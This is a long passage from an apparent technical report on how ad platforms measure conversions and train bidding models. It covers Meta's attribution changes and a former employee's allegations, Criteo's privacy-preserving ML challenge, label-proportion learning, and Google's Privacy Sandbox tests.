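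The setting affects reports, but Meta has not said whether it affects bids. Rijo (2026), in *Meta Pixel counts more sales from Nov 12*, adds that Meta has not explained whether it will include the value of each purchase or how it will handle consent. If only the campaign's name reaches Meta, the bidder could use the new sales to correct a campaign's total but could not learn which person's click led to a purchase. Google, by contrast, says in *About on-device conversion measurement for iOS App campaigns* that its own on-device matching improves both reporting and campaign optimization.

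For now, an advertiser that sees more sales in Meta's reports can't be sure that its ads have improved. The change came 15 days before Black Friday, when sales rise anyway. Yiqi Wu, who runs the e-commerce tracking company Aimerce, advised shops to compare the purchases Meta claims with their own orders and watch how the ratio changes. This comparison would reveal an inflated total but not credit given to the wrong ad, as the news and recipe campaigns showed.

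### Sellers that measure their own results

Google and Meta sell ads, estimate how many sales the ads produced, and run the software that bids on the advertiser's behalf. In the shoe shop's case, overestimating sales by 25% raised the cost of the same 10,000 clicks from $12,800 to $16,000. The platform earned an extra $3,200, and its report showed that the campaign had met its target.

This gives a platform a reason to be less careful about overcounting than about undercounting. Undercounting lowers bids and makes the ads look worse than they are, so the platform and the advertiser both gain from correcting it. Correcting overcounting may lose the platform revenue. Still, advertisers can compare the reports with their own sales records, and a platform that exaggerated too much would risk losing customers. Google's policy of leaving out uncertain conversions also works against its short-term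 interest.

Meta has argued for years that simple attribution rules give its ads too little credit. Rijo cites a Meta paper covering 307 studies and 54 advertisers, in which the median undervaluation was 31%. He also points to an indirect benefit of counting more sales. According to Meta, purchases cost 28% more in sets of ads that fell short of its recommended 50 conversions a week. A higher count could help more advertisers reach 50, but the extra records would improve bidding only if the bidder uses them.

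Samujjal Purkayastha, a former Meta product manager, has accused the company of inflating results in a simpler way. He worked on Shops ads, which promoted products that people could buy inside Facebook and Instagram. In a complaint to an employment tribunal in London, he alleged that Meta had overstated these ads' return on ad spend, which is sales revenue divided by the cost of the ads. According to PPC Land, he said that Meta counted shipping fees and taxes as revenue for Shops ads but not for its standard ads, and did not tell advertisers. He alleged that Meta's own data scientists found in early 2024 that this had inflated the figure by 17–19%. By his account, if a customer paid $100 for shoes and $18 for shipping and tax, Meta would report $118 in revenue for a Shops ad.

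Purkayastha said that without the extra revenue, Shops ads did no better than ordinary ones and his team had missed its main performance target. He also alleged that Meta subsidized the ads' bids by up to 100%, so a $1 bid could compete as if it were $2. The subsidy would have led Meta to show the ads more often and made them seem more successful.

Purkayastha's complaint also covers Aggregated Event Measurement. He said that the original version estimated conversions for people who had refused tracking. A second version, he said, was introduced soon afterwards and used names, email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details to match people's activity on Meta's apps with their purchases elsewhere. He believed that this bypassed Apple's privacy rules. If he is right, this matching, like the fingerprinting discussed earlier, could explain part of Meta's recovery.

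In a statement quoted in Mumbrella's *‘A crack in the wall’*, Meta said that "allegations related to the integrity of our advertising practices are without merit." An advertising consultant told Mumbrella that Shops ads might have taken the shipping and tax amounts automatically from the shop's own software, but thought the decision to include them would still have been mainly Meta's.

Meta dismissed Purkayastha in February 2025, and he asked the London Central Employment Tribunal to give him back his job until it decided his claim. The tribunal refused on August 20, 2025. Its one-sentence judgment, *Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Limited and others* (2025), does not rule on the allegations. Mumbrella reported that the case was continuing, and the tribunal does not appear to have published a decision on the allegations since.

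## The Criteo challenge: training a bidding model on noisy totals

Google and Meta fill in missing labels with estimates, but a platform that knows how many people bought can also train a model on the totals. In 2021 Criteo, a French company that buys online ads for shops, ran a public competition to see how well this works. The winning model's prediction error was about 2.5% higher than that of a model trained on complete individual records. Discarding 90–99% of the individual records would raise the error by about as much.

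The competition ran from May to August 2021 as part of AdKDD, a workshop on the science of advertising. *Lessons from the AdKDD'21 Privacy-Preserving ML Challenge* (Diemert, Fabre and colleagues, 2022), by six researchers at Criteo and three at Meta, describes the setup and results. Browser makers were discussing systems in which an advertiser's bidding model would run inside each person's browser. The model could use detailed information about that person to set a bid, but the advertiser could train it only on noisy totals. In the competition, Criteo imitated a version proposed for Google's Chrome.

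### 88 million ad views in 190 tables

Criteo started with about 92 million records of ads it had shown. Each record had 19 features and two labels: whether the person clicked (about 10% did) and whether there was a sale (about 0.5%). During the competition, Criteo kept 88 million of these records secret and published 190 tables of totals calculated from them, one for each feature and one for each of the 171 pairs of features. A table for a pair listed the combinations of the two features' values, with the number of ad views, clicks and sales for each.

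Criteo then added random noise to every number, drawing it from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 17, so about two-thirds of the numbers were off by 17 or less. These four rows, from an illustration by Diemert and colleagues, show how noise of this size affects the click counts.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Ad views | Actual clicks | Published clicks | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | 1,000 | 123 | 135.7 | +10% |
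| 3 | B | 3,000 | 23 | −2.5 | −111% |
| 8 | B | 225 | 111 | 99.5 | −10% |
| 7 | B | 22,500 | 1,711 | 1,731.6 | +1% |

The noise hardly matters in the last row, but it turns 23 clicks into a negative number in the second.

Criteo added the noise to provide differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change what Criteo publishes. An ad view appears in one row of each of the 190 tables and can change three numbers in that row by 1 each. Across all the tables, it can therefore shift the totals by a Euclidean distance of at most √(190 × 3), or about 24. The noise has to grow with this distance to give the same level of privacy, so publishing more tables makes each of them less accurate.

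The guarantee's strength depends on a number called ε, with lower values giving more privacy. Criteo's noise corresponds to an ε of 10, which is a weak guarantee. Apart from a tiny chance of failure, adding one record can make any published result at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. Under a standard formula, an ε of 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 160. The guarantee also covers only a single ad view, so protecting a person who saw many ads would take more noise.

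Participants also got two sets of individual records. One was about a thousandth the size of the secret dataset and included labels. The other had about a million records without labels, and Criteo scored the teams on how well they predicted the missing labels.

### Why totals can replace labels

For each record in the small labeled set, most teams looked up the click rates of the matching table rows and added them as new columns. They then trained a standard model on the expanded set. The other successful method was to train a logistic regression on the totals, and only the top two teams used it or a variant of it.

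This model gives every table row a weight. To make a prediction for an ad view, it adds up the weights of all the rows that the view belongs to. It then converts the sum, s, into a probability of a click:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training looks for the weights that make the recorded outcomes most likely. For one ad view with label y (1 for a click, 0 for none), the logarithm of the likelihood is

y × s − log(1 + e^s)

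The slope of this expression with respect to s is y − p, the difference between the label and the prediction. A row's weight affects s only for ad views in that row. Adding up the slopes therefore gives the gradient, which shows how to adjust the weight:

gradient for a row = (sum of y in the row) − (sum of p in the row)

The first sum is the row's total number of clicks, which Criteo published. The second is the number of clicks the model predicts, which the team can calculate from the features of the ad views without knowing which views led to clicks.

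Participants didn't have the features of the 88 million secret records, but they could estimate the second sum from the unlabeled ones. For example, the first row of the table above has 1,000 ad views. If the unlabeled set contains 50 ad views with the same two values, and the current model predicts four clicks among them, scaling up by 1,000/50 gives 80 clicks. Criteo published 135.7, so training raises the row's weight. The true figure of 123 would also have raised it, but slightly less. Training repeats this for all rows until the predicted and published totals roughly agree. They don't agree exactly because the teams also penalized large weights to avoid fitting the model to chance patterns.

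Because the split is exact, a team with noiseless tables and the features of all 88 million ad views could train the same logistic model as someone with all the individual labels. A platform may have one advantage over the participants, since it can record the features of every click on its own pages. But it would also need a total for every pair of feature values, and Apple's reports divide sales into far fewer groups.

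### The results

Criteo scored predictions by log-loss, which heavily penalizes a model for being confident and wrong. Because its size depends on how common clicks or sales are, Diemert and colleagues also calculated the share of uncertainty that a model explains:

share explained = 1 − (model's log-loss / log-loss from always predicting the average)

| Training data | Log-loss, clicks | Share explained, clicks | Log-loss, sales | Share explained, sales |
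|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate only | 0.3245 | 0 | 0.0259 | 0 |
| Totals alone | – | 0.265 | – | 0.284 |
| Totals and individual records (winning team) | 0.2287 | 0.295 | 0.0176 | 0.322 |
| All individual records with labels | 0.2232 | 0.312 | 0.0172 | 0.338 |

Of the 177 participants, 62 did better than always predicting the average. The team i486DX2 won both tasks, with a log-loss 2.47% worse than the full-data model's for clicks and 2.35% worse for sales. In a forum post after the competition, *Thanks for the competition!* (guruqu, 2021), a team member called its best solution "surprisingly simple" and said fancier additions had helped less.

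The team used the test records as its unlabeled sample, an advantage that a live bidder would lack because it can't train on the features of ad views that haven't happened yet. When Diemert and colleagues replaced the test records with others, the score didn't fall by much if they also adjusted the penalty on large weights, but it fell sharply with a weak penalty. They suspected that the model was overfitting to rare combinations of features, but had no clear explanation.

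### Noise mattered less than missing records

Removing all the noise would have improved the logistic method's share explained by less than 0.001. Many rows contained thousands of ad views, which made an error of 17 negligible. Random errors in smaller rows also partly cancel out, because each prediction combines the weights of many rows. In tests with more noise, the logistic method fell behind the one that used the small labeled set at a standard deviation of very roughly 1,000 for clicks, and at a lower level for sales, which are rarer.

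The missing individual records did much more harm. Diemert and colleagues trained ordinary models on smaller and smaller parts of the full dataset to find the point at which they did no better than the private methods. Even with about 3.5 million unlabeled records, the logistic method did only about as well as an ordinary model trained on 10% of the full dataset. With fewer individual records, its performance was closer to that of a model trained on 1%.

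Losing so much data can raise log-loss by only 2.5% because each additional record helps less than the one before. A few million records are enough to learn how people respond to common combinations of ad, website and device. The next 80 million mostly improve predictions for rare combinations.

The competition did not measure what this would cost advertisers. Log-loss is an average over all ad views, so it could understate the cost of errors concentrated among a few valuable customers. Diemert and colleagues considered the loss in performance significant for the industry and called for different privacy systems or a breakthrough in learning from totals. Criteo had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it has published the full dataset so that others can check the results.

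They also expected a live system to do worse. Reports would arrive late, and advertisers might be able to request fewer tables. The individual records might also come from an unrepresentative group, whereas Criteo had split its records at random. For example, a bidder that got individual records only from people who accept tracking could combine accurate totals with records from the wrong mix of people.

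### Training without any individual records

The totals-only scores in the table come from a method that replaces the unlabeled records with simulated ones. Criteo's Gilotte and Rohde proposed it in 2021, and *Learning from aggregated data with a maximum entropy model* (Gilotte, Ben Yahmed and Rohde, 2022) developed it further. Many different distributions of ad views could have produced the same published totals, so the method chooses the one with the highest entropy, roughly the one that adds no patterns beyond those in the totals. It then draws artificial ad views from this distribution and trains the model on them and the published totals.

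The method explained 26.5% of the uncertainty about clicks, compared with 31.1% for a logistic regression trained on every record. One difficulty was that some features had very many possible values. Grouping similar values raised the share to 28.5%, but the researchers needed 4 million individual records to decide which values to group.

Forming the groups from the published tables instead made the noise a problem, although it had mattered little before. Adding up 1,000 rows also adds up their noise, giving the total noise a standard deviation of 17 × √1,000, or about 540. Training was also about 100 times slower than with individual records.

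Even without noise, tables of pairs can mislead a model. Suppose half of viewers speak French and half speak Spanish, and each viewer is equally likely to see an ad in either language. A third feature records whether the ad's language matches the viewer's. Suppose also that people click on 75% of matching ads and 25% of the others.

The table for viewer language and ad language shows this difference, and so do the tables that include the third feature. But no table covers all three features, so the tables don't show that the third follows from the first two. The maximum-entropy method treats the first two features together and the third feature as independent pieces of evidence. Each gives odds of 3 to 1 for a click on a matching ad, so together they give 9 to 1. The model predicts a click rate of 90% for matching ads and 10% for the rest. It therefore bids 20% too much for matching ads and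 60% too little for the others, and more data would not correct this.

Gilotte and colleagues give an abstract version of this example but did not find the problem in practice. They tested 220 sets of three features from Criteo's data, and the method always came within 0.001 of a model trained on individual records.

### Groups that are not random

Criteo's tables hid the features as well as the labels. In a related problem called learning from label proportions, the platform has the features of every click but gets only the share of clicks in each group that led to sales. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2025) shows that a good method can learn roughly as much from n clicks in random groups of k as from n/k individually labeled clicks. A million clicks in groups of 100 would be about as useful as 10,000 individually labeled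 clicks. The paper also cites a proof that no method can do better in some cases. The result doesn't apply directly to Criteo's 190 overlapping tables, but it suggests why replacing labels with totals can be like losing most of the data.

They also tested several methods on an older set of Criteo click data, using groups of up to 2,048 ad views. One simple method adjusts the model until its average prediction for each group matches the reported share. It worked well for small groups but became biased as the groups grew, and their own method did much better on the larger groups.

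Both the theory and these tests assume that groups form at random, but advertising reports typically group people by something they share, such as the campaign they saw. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that methods designed for random groups perform worse when the members of a group resemble one another.

Their alternative gets more information from each total. Suppose three of the ten clicks in a group led to sales. One model could match the average by predicting a 30% chance of a sale for every click, and another by predicting three certain sales and seven certain failures. Six of the 90 ordered pairs of different clicks, or 6.7%, consist of two sales. The first model predicts 9% (0.3 × 0.3) and the second 6.7%, so matching this figure as well as the average favors the model that distinguishes between clicks. The figure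 doesn't identify which three clicks led to sales, so the model still has to learn that by comparing many groups. In tests on standard benchmark datasets, the method improved results for several ways of forming groups.

### Soft labels

Twitter's approach, introduced earlier, fills in a label for each click instead of relying on totals. The label y appears in the gradient only as part of y − p, so it can be an estimated probability, called a soft label, instead of a 0 or 1.

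O'Brien and colleagues estimated these probabilities with a small separate model, using signals such as where on the ad a person tapped. Suppose 6% of taps on a "buy now" button lead to a sale, but only 1% of taps on the picture do. An unlabeled tap on the button then gets a label of 0.06. The main model trains on true and soft labels together, with this loss for a soft label z:

loss = −z × log(p) − (1 − z) × log(1 − p)

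The loss is lowest when p equals z, so training on this label moves the prediction toward 6%. The main model can't use the tap's position as an input because it has to set the bid before anyone taps. Instead, it learns which people and ads tend to produce taps on the button.

In the Twitter simulation, soft labels helped most when every iPhone label was missing, and made almost no difference when 80% of users still had true labels. They also reduced overfitting, which was severe when few labels remained.

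Soft labels can hide differences between customers. If new and returning customers tap the button equally often, but returning customers buy twice as often afterwards, both groups get the same soft labels. The main model then learns too little from those clicks about the difference.

### One sale and several possible clicks

In their 2026 paper, Applebaum and colleagues use the term "attribution set" for a group of recent clicks when a platform knows only that one of them led to a sale. Their method estimates what the clicks behind sales have in common, without identifying any of them. Labeling one click in each set as the sale, whether chosen at random or as the most likely candidate, would mislabel many clicks.

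Suppose each set contains four equally likely candidates, and 40% of all clicks happen in the evening. Among the candidates, the share is 50%. A quarter of the candidates are true sources of sales, and the other three-quarters should resemble clicks in general. If b is the share of true sources that happened in the evening, then

0.50 = 0.25 × b + 0.75 × 0.40

so b is 0.80. Labeling random candidates as sales would put the share at 50% and make evening clicks look much less valuable than they are. The full method applies the same correction to the model's loss. Like the Criteo gradient, the loss splits into one part that needs no labels and another that is proportional to the label.

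The correction depends on the assumed probability of one-quarter being right. If the probability for the candidates being compared were one-half, the same data would give a b of 0.60. An error in this probability biases the model, and more sales don't remove the bias. The simple version also assumes that the other candidates resemble clicks in general. If all the candidates come from one campaign with an unusual audience, the comparison should use clicks from that campaign.

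The cost in data depends on how evenly the probability is spread:

effective number of candidates = 1 / (sum of the squared probabilities)

This factor is ten for ten equally likely candidates. If the latest click has a probability of one-half, the one before it a quarter, and so on, the factor never exceeds three, however long the list. Applebaum and colleagues describe the data requirement as growing by this factor, which is where the tenfold figure given earlier comes from. However, their limit on the model's error grows by the same factor and shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data, so restoring the original limit with ten equally likely candidates could take a hundred times as much data. The limit is a worst-case guarantee, and a real model may need less.

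They tested the method on handwritten digits, photographs and simulated particle collisions, but not on advertising data. It clearly outperformed both simple solutions on all three. The photo test required telling animals from machines. Once each set had four or more candidates, the simple solutions did no better on this test than always answering "animal", which was correct 60% of the time.

### A larger dataset

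Criteo's 2021 data had only 19 features, with no labels showing which ones a browser's privacy rules would allow. *CriteoPrivateAds* (Sebbar, Odic and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset that lets researchers test more realistic restrictions. It covers 100 million ad views over 30 days, with more than 100 features in five groups. The groups reflect what Protected Audience, a Chrome system for choosing ads inside the browser, would make available for training and for bidding. The largest group has about 80 features, which combine information about a person from different websites and would be unavailable under Chrome's rules. Researchers can train a model with and without these features to estimate how much they improve its performance.

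The dataset also includes the delay before each click or sale, so researchers can simulate late reports. They can calculate their own noisy totals, as in the 2021 competition, or add noise during training. The dataset is less suitable for testing privacy protection over a whole month, because each person's identifier changes daily.

Criteo removed many ad views without clicks, partly so that the data would contain enough examples of clicks. As a result, 36% of the remaining ad views led to a click, far more than in live advertising. To imitate a real click rate of 1%, a researcher has to give each view without a click about 56 times as much weight as a view with one. Without that correction, the average prediction, and therefore the average bid, would be about 36 times too high.

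Sebbar and colleagues publish baseline scores only for logistic regressions trained without privacy restrictions, and leave tests of private methods to others. By August 2026, Google's status page listed Protected Audience for removal, according to *When Privacy Moves ML-Mediated Decisions On Device* (2026). Researchers can still regroup the features to match another system's rules.

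## Chrome's cookie replacement: bidding models trained on degraded reports

Criteo's competition imitated a browser privacy system using stored records, but in 2024 Google and other ad companies tested working privacy tools on live Chrome traffic. For ads on Search and YouTube, Google also trained separate bidding models on sales matched with the help of third-party cookies and on reports from the tool it had built to replace those cookies. Using the replacement reduced Google's revenue by up to 10% on Search and by 10–20% on YouTube.

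At the time, Google was planning to remove third-party cookies from Chrome and offer a set of replacements called the Privacy Sandbox. The replacement for measuring conversions was the Attribution Reporting API, a set of commands that an ad company's code could use to make the browser link an ad to a sale.

### Two kinds of report

With third-party cookies, an ad company links ads to sales on its own servers, whereas the Attribution Reporting API has the browser make the link. The browser records that someone saw or clicked on an ad (Google, 2024). If that person later buys something on the advertiser's website, the browser matches the two events and sends two kinds of report.

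An event-level report describes what followed a single click or view. According to Google's *Constraints on Aggregation Reporting data for Attribution Reporting*, it holds 64 bits about the ad, enough to give every click its own number. But it holds only three bits about the conversion, so the advertiser has to describe every possible outcome with eight codes. After a view without a click, the report has only one bit for the conversion. A click can produce at most three reports, which arrive between an hour and 30 days later.

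The browser also deliberately replaces some true results with random ones, by default for 0.24% of clicks. Even this small share can distort sales counts because sales are also rare. Suppose 10,000 clicks lead to 200 sales, and each random result reports one sale that never happened. The browser randomizes the results of about 24 clicks, so the reports show about 224 sales, 12% too many. If only 20 of the 10,000 clicks had led to a sale, the false sales would outnumber the real ones.

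An ad company can correct the total because it knows how often the browser randomizes. Subtracting the expected 24 leaves a random error of about five sales in either direction, which matters less as the number of clicks grows. The company still can't tell which clicks have false labels.

Summary reports give totals, such as the value of all purchases from one campaign in one country. The browser encrypts a record of each sale, and a separate service sums the records and adds random noise to the result. These reports can hold much more detail than three bits, but they don't show which click led to which sale. Google's *Measurement implementation guide* notes that ad companies often used summary reports to inform advertisers and event-level reports to train bidders.

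### The same noise in a large campaign and a thin slice

Each ad click or view has a contribution budget of 65,536 units, which limits how much it can add to the totals. The noise depends on this budget and on ε, the privacy setting introduced with Criteo's competition. Google's *Understanding noise in summary reports* gives the standard deviation as

(65,536 / ε) × √2

With an ε of 10, this is about 9,267 units. To convert units to dollars, an advertiser has to decide how many units each dollar is worth. In an example from Google's *Working with noise*, the largest purchase an advertiser expects is $2,000, so it counts each dollar as 32 units, and a $2,000 purchase uses nearly the whole budget. The noise in dollars is then

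9,267 / 32 ≈ $290

The noise is the same size for every total, even a total of zero. For a campaign with $20,000 in sales, a typical error of $290 is about 1.4%. For a slice of the campaign with $200 in sales, such as one product in one small country, the same error is 145%, and the report might easily show negative sales.

Adding up small slices gives a less accurate total than requesting the total directly. If the advertiser divides its $20,000 campaign into 100 slices of $200 and sums them, the noise in the sum is √100 × $290, or $2,900. That is an error of about 14%, ten times the error from requesting only the total. Requesting hourly reports instead of a daily one has a similar effect, because the service adds fresh noise 24 times.

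Counting sales requires less of the budget than adding up their value. Suppose the advertiser gives half the budget to each and allows one sale per click. Each sale then adds 32,768 units to the count, and the noise is about 0.3 sales. If the advertiser allows up to 20 sales per click, each sale can add only a twentieth as much, and the noise grows to almost six sales. Giving the purchase total only half the budget also doubles its noise, to about $580.

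These choices affected accuracy enough for Google to automate them. *Summary Reports Optimization in the Privacy Sandbox Attribution Reporting API*, by Aksu, Ghazi and colleagues at Google (2023), presents methods for dividing the budget. Google's *How ad-tech providers can approach Privacy Sandbox testing and implementation* (2023) says its ads teams chose separate settings for each advertiser, based partly on how many conversions the advertiser had. The teams also combined the two kinds of report to build a fuller record of individual ads and their results.

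Ad companies could also reduce the noise by raising ε, which Google let them set as high as 64 for testing. At that level, the $290 falls to about $45. But the privacy guarantee becomes almost meaningless, since one person's record could in theory make a published result e⁶⁴ (a 28-digit number) times as likely.

### Browsers with and without cookies

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) oversaw the tests because it was concerned that removing cookies would hurt Google's competitors more than Google. Its results appear in the CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025). Chrome randomly assigned browsers to groups, including these three:

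| Share of Chrome traffic | Third-party cookies | Replacement tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Yes | Not used for bidding |
| 0.75% | No | Yes |
| 0.25% | No | No |

Another 7.5% of traffic kept its cookies, but testers were supposed to bid as if the cookies were gone. This gave smaller companies enough data to work with but made the test less realistic, because rivals outside the experiment could still use cookies to bid in the same auctions.

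From January to March 2024, Google tested three tools together on ads it placed on other companies' websites: the Attribution Reporting API; Protected Audience, which chooses ads inside the browser; and Topics, which gives advertisers a rough idea of a person's interests. The table compares browsers that had the tools with browsers that had cookies. The last column gives the CMA's estimates of how much worse the results would have been without the tools.

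| Measure | Google product | Change from cookies | Percentage points recovered by the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers' spending | Display & Video 360 | −14% | 10 |
| Advertisers' spending | Google Ads | −11% | 10 |
| Recorded conversions per dollar | Display & Video 360 | −32% | 55 |
| Recorded conversions per dollar | Google Ads | −3% | 1 |
| Publishers' revenue per ad view | Google Ad Manager | −27% | 13 |
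| Publishers' revenue per ad view | AdSense | −15% | 3 |

Remarketing, which shows ads to people who have already visited the advertiser's site, was affected most. Google's *Results from our display ads experiment with the Privacy Sandbox APIs* (2024) reports that spending on campaigns aimed only at these people was 45% lower on Google Ads and 51% lower on Display & Video 360. Both are tools for buying ads, but Display & Video 360 buys more of them through other companies' auctions.

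Ten other testers measured publishers' revenue per ad view, and all found a decrease, with a median of 30% and a range of roughly 20% to 50%. Some of this loss might have been temporary, because few companies had adapted their systems to the new tools, so fewer bidders competed for ads in the browsers without cookies. The tools also made ads load more slowly.

### Fewer sales or fewer sales seen

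The 32% fall in conversions per dollar on Display & Video 360 is hard to interpret because Google counted conversions differently in the two groups. It used cookies and its other existing methods in one group and the Attribution Reporting API in the other. The comparison therefore combines two effects:

recorded conversions per dollar = actual conversions per dollar × share recorded

Suppose an advertiser spends $1,000 in each group, and Google records 100 sales with cookies and 68 without. The ads without cookies may have been less effective and produced only 68 sales. They may also have produced 100 sales, of which the API missed 32, or 85, of which it missed 17. A larger experiment would have estimated the 32% drop more precisely, but it wouldn't have shown which of these had happened.

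The same problem affects the 55 points that the tools apparently recovered. Browsers with neither cookies nor tools had no Attribution Reporting API, so Google could record fewer of their sales. Some of the improvement may have come from the API recording more sales rather than from better ads producing more.

The CMA notes that Google could have avoided this by counting sales with the same technology in both groups, while still letting the bidders learn from different data. Kobayashi, Johnson and Gu kept the counting method the same when they tested Protected Audience with a company that buys ads. They also found fewer conversions per dollar without cookies, although the evidence was weak and covered only sales that followed a click. At least part of Google's 32% loss was therefore probably real, but their result doesn't show how much.

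In Google's results for Display & Video 360, recorded conversions per dollar fell by just 5% for campaigns that aimed only at conversions, compared with 32% for all campaigns. These campaigns may have lost less because their bidders adapted better. But a bidder that learns from recorded conversions may also shift spending toward places where Google can still record them. If it did, recorded conversions per dollar would fall less than actual sales per dollar.

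### Counting the same sales twice

Google tested the accuracy of the counts separately in March 2024. It left cookies on and measured the same conversions with both cookies and the API, so the number of actual sales could not differ. For each campaign it calculated

error = |API count − cookie count| / cookie count

Google considered an error above 20% very high. On two of the three products tested, Campaign Manager 360 and Display & Video 360, over two-thirds of campaigns exceeded that level for sales that followed a click, and over 95% did for sales that followed a view without a click. On the third product, Search Ads 360, the vast majority of campaigns had errors of 20% or less for sales that followed a click.

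Clicks were easier to measure than views because Google can track them without third-party cookies. When someone clicks an ad, the shop's website can save the click code from the ad's web address in a first-party cookie, which belongs to the site the person is visiting, and send the code back to Google when the person buys something. Someone who only sees an ad never opens that address, so Google had to rely entirely on the API for purchases that followed a view.

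Many errors came from ads that the browser never recorded. Other companies' code often left out the instruction that registers an ad with the API, so no later sale could be linked to that ad. The API also limited Google to reporting at most 20 conversions after each ad view or click, and only on three websites chosen in advance. When Google excluded traffic that wasn't ready for the API, 56% of campaigns on Campaign Manager 360 and 66% on Display & Video 360 still had click-conversion errors above 20%. The share of campaigns with view-conversion errors of 60–100% fell from 85% to 65%.

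These gaps systematically lower the API's sales counts, because the API can't credit a sale to an unregistered ad. The errors were largest for campaigns that relied most on third-party cookies. An advertiser that used the API's counts to compare campaigns would have moved money away from those campaigns even if they were selling as much as the others.

Random noise did some harm too. Five other ad buyers ran similar tests, and most of their measures worsened by 20–50%. Campaigns with many conversions suffered less, as the $290 example suggests. Testers who raised ε recovered considerably more conversions, and they generally argued that only the highest setting was good enough. Noise hardly mattered in Criteo's competition, but the tables there came from 88 million ad views, far more than a small shop's campaign has.

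### Separate bidders for Search and YouTube

Errors in a report may not cause equally large errors in bids, because a bidding model combines many reports and can draw on other information about each person. To measure the effect on bids, Google ran another test with ads shown on its own sites, Search and YouTube. These sites need outside data because the sales usually happen on the advertiser's website.

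Google randomly divided browsers into two groups. It measured conversions in one group with its existing methods, including third-party cookies, and in the other with the Attribution Reporting API in place of those cookies. It then trained separate automated bidding models on each group's data. The Search campaigns all had a target cost per conversion, and the YouTube campaigns ran video ads optimized for conversions. Google also compared cookie and API counts of the same sales, as in the earlier test.

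The Search and YouTube test is the closest Google came to Meta's experiment with click optimization, because it changed only how sales were measured. Display ads in the combined test had also lost the cookies used to choose whom to target. Meta, however, changed the goal from purchases to clicks, while Google kept the same goal and made the records of it worse.

Google's *Measurement testing guide*, written for other companies that wanted to run such a test, warns that if the cookie model learns from all traffic and the API model from only 1% of it, the API model may do worse simply because it has less data. The guide therefore recommends training each model on as much data as possible and for the same length of time. It also recommends leaving cookies on in both groups and using them to count conversions, so that the API affects the bids but not the measurement of results.

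The table shows what the CMA published about Google's test. It gave the revenue losses as ranges, apparently to protect confidential figures.

| Result with the API instead of third-party cookies | Search | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns with conversion counts more than 20% off | 15% | 25% |
| Loss of revenue | 0–10% | 10–20% |
| Loss of revenue where most conversions depended on third-party cookies | 10–20% | 30–40% |

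YouTube lost more partly because it depended more on third-party cookies. The Search figures cover only conversions after a click, which first-party cookies can often link to the ad. The YouTube figures also include people who watched an ad and later bought something without clicking. But YouTube's counts were less accurate even when the two relied on cookies to a similar extent. Google said this might be because it was already using some API features for Search but not yet for YouTube.

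### What the lost revenue means

The revenue losses show that the worse labels changed what advertisers paid. They don't show how many sales the advertisers lost. A bidder that meets its target satisfies this equation:

spending = target cost per conversion × recorded conversions

Spending can therefore fall because the ads sell less or because the API records fewer of their sales. Suppose the shoe shop has a target of $40 and gets 100 sales from Search ads in a first-price auction. If the API misses 10% of the sales, the model's bids fall by 10%. The result then depends on the other bidders.

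| | Actual sales | Recorded sales | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| With cookies | 100 | 100 | $4,000 |
| API misses 10% of every advertiser's sales | 100 | 90 | $3,600 |
| API misses 10% of this shop's sales only | 90 | 81 | $3,240 |

In the second row, all the bids fall together, so the same ads win. The shop gets the same number of sales for $400 less, and only Google is worse off. In the third row, the shop loses some auctions to rivals, and with them an assumed 10% of its sales. Google's revenue from the shop falls by 19%, about twice the percentage drop in the shop's sales.

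Google's test probably included some of both. It assigned whole browsers to groups, so when two campaigns in the test competed to reach the same person, their bidding models had been trained on the same kind of data. In Meta's experiment, an advertiser lost its purchase labels while its rivals kept theirs. But even in Google's test, the API would not have missed the same share of every advertiser's sales, and advertisers who set their bids by hand would not have lowered them automatically.

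As in the example of the two phones, an advertiser could correct an even undercount by raising its target. Google adjusted its results for changes that advertisers would make after the test ended, but it told the CMA that the adjustment would not fully capture their long-term response.

The last row of the results suggests that the undercount was uneven. Revenue fell much more where most conversions depended on third-party cookies, so the API model had apparently learned to assign that traffic a lower value. As with phone A, raising the target enough to correct this would make the other bids too high.

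Measuring the damage to advertisers would require knowing how many sales each model actually produced per dollar. If Google followed its own advice and counted conversions with cookies in both groups, it had data it could have used to estimate this. The CMA's summary gives only the revenue losses and the errors in the counts.

### How far the results apply

The CMA found no serious flaw in the design of the Search and YouTube test, but the test measured a tool that was still under development. Google included only one of its conversion-tracking systems because the others weren't ready to work with the API. Including them would probably have made the losses larger, but Google was still improving how it used the API and expected better results later.

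Google also objected to comparing the test with its results for ads on other companies' websites, because the campaigns, methods and tools were different. The CMA considered a cautious comparison reasonable. Search lost less than display advertising, but YouTube's losses were within the range that companies selling display ads had reported, even though YouTube had lost only some of its conversion data and the display ads had also lost cookies for targeting. This suggests that damaged labels alone can cause substantial losses for a bidder, although the ranges are too wide to tell how much of the display losses came from damaged labels.

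Google had an interest in the comparison because the low losses on Search support the CMA's original concern. We would also expect low losses there, since search ads depend less on tracking.

### Chrome keeps its cookies

Google never put the replacement into general use. In July 2024, it gave up its plan to remove third-party cookies and proposed asking Chrome users whether to keep them. On April 22, 2025, it dropped that proposal and left Chrome's existing cookie settings in place. On October 17, 2025, according to the CMA (2025), Google announced that it would retire the Attribution Reporting API, Protected Audience and Topics. Their removal from Chrome was to follow during 2026. Also on October 17, the CMA released Google from its promises about the project, although all fifteen respondents to its consultation had objected.

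Nobody found out how bidding models trained on Chrome's replacement reports would have performed if the whole market had relied on them. During the tests, cookies still worked in most browsers, and companies could use models trained on years of cookie data. After a full switch, that data would have become less useful each month, and new models would have had to learn from the results of their own bids. A model that undervalued certain customers would have shown them fewer ads and received fewer reports about them. Those reports would also have been noisiest for small advertisers. Other companies might have found ways to fill the gaps, as they did after Apple blocked cookies on the iPhone, or Google might have relied more on modeled conversions. The tests were too short to show whether the errors would have grown or whether advertisers would have learned to correct them.

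## Checking the reward against randomized experiments

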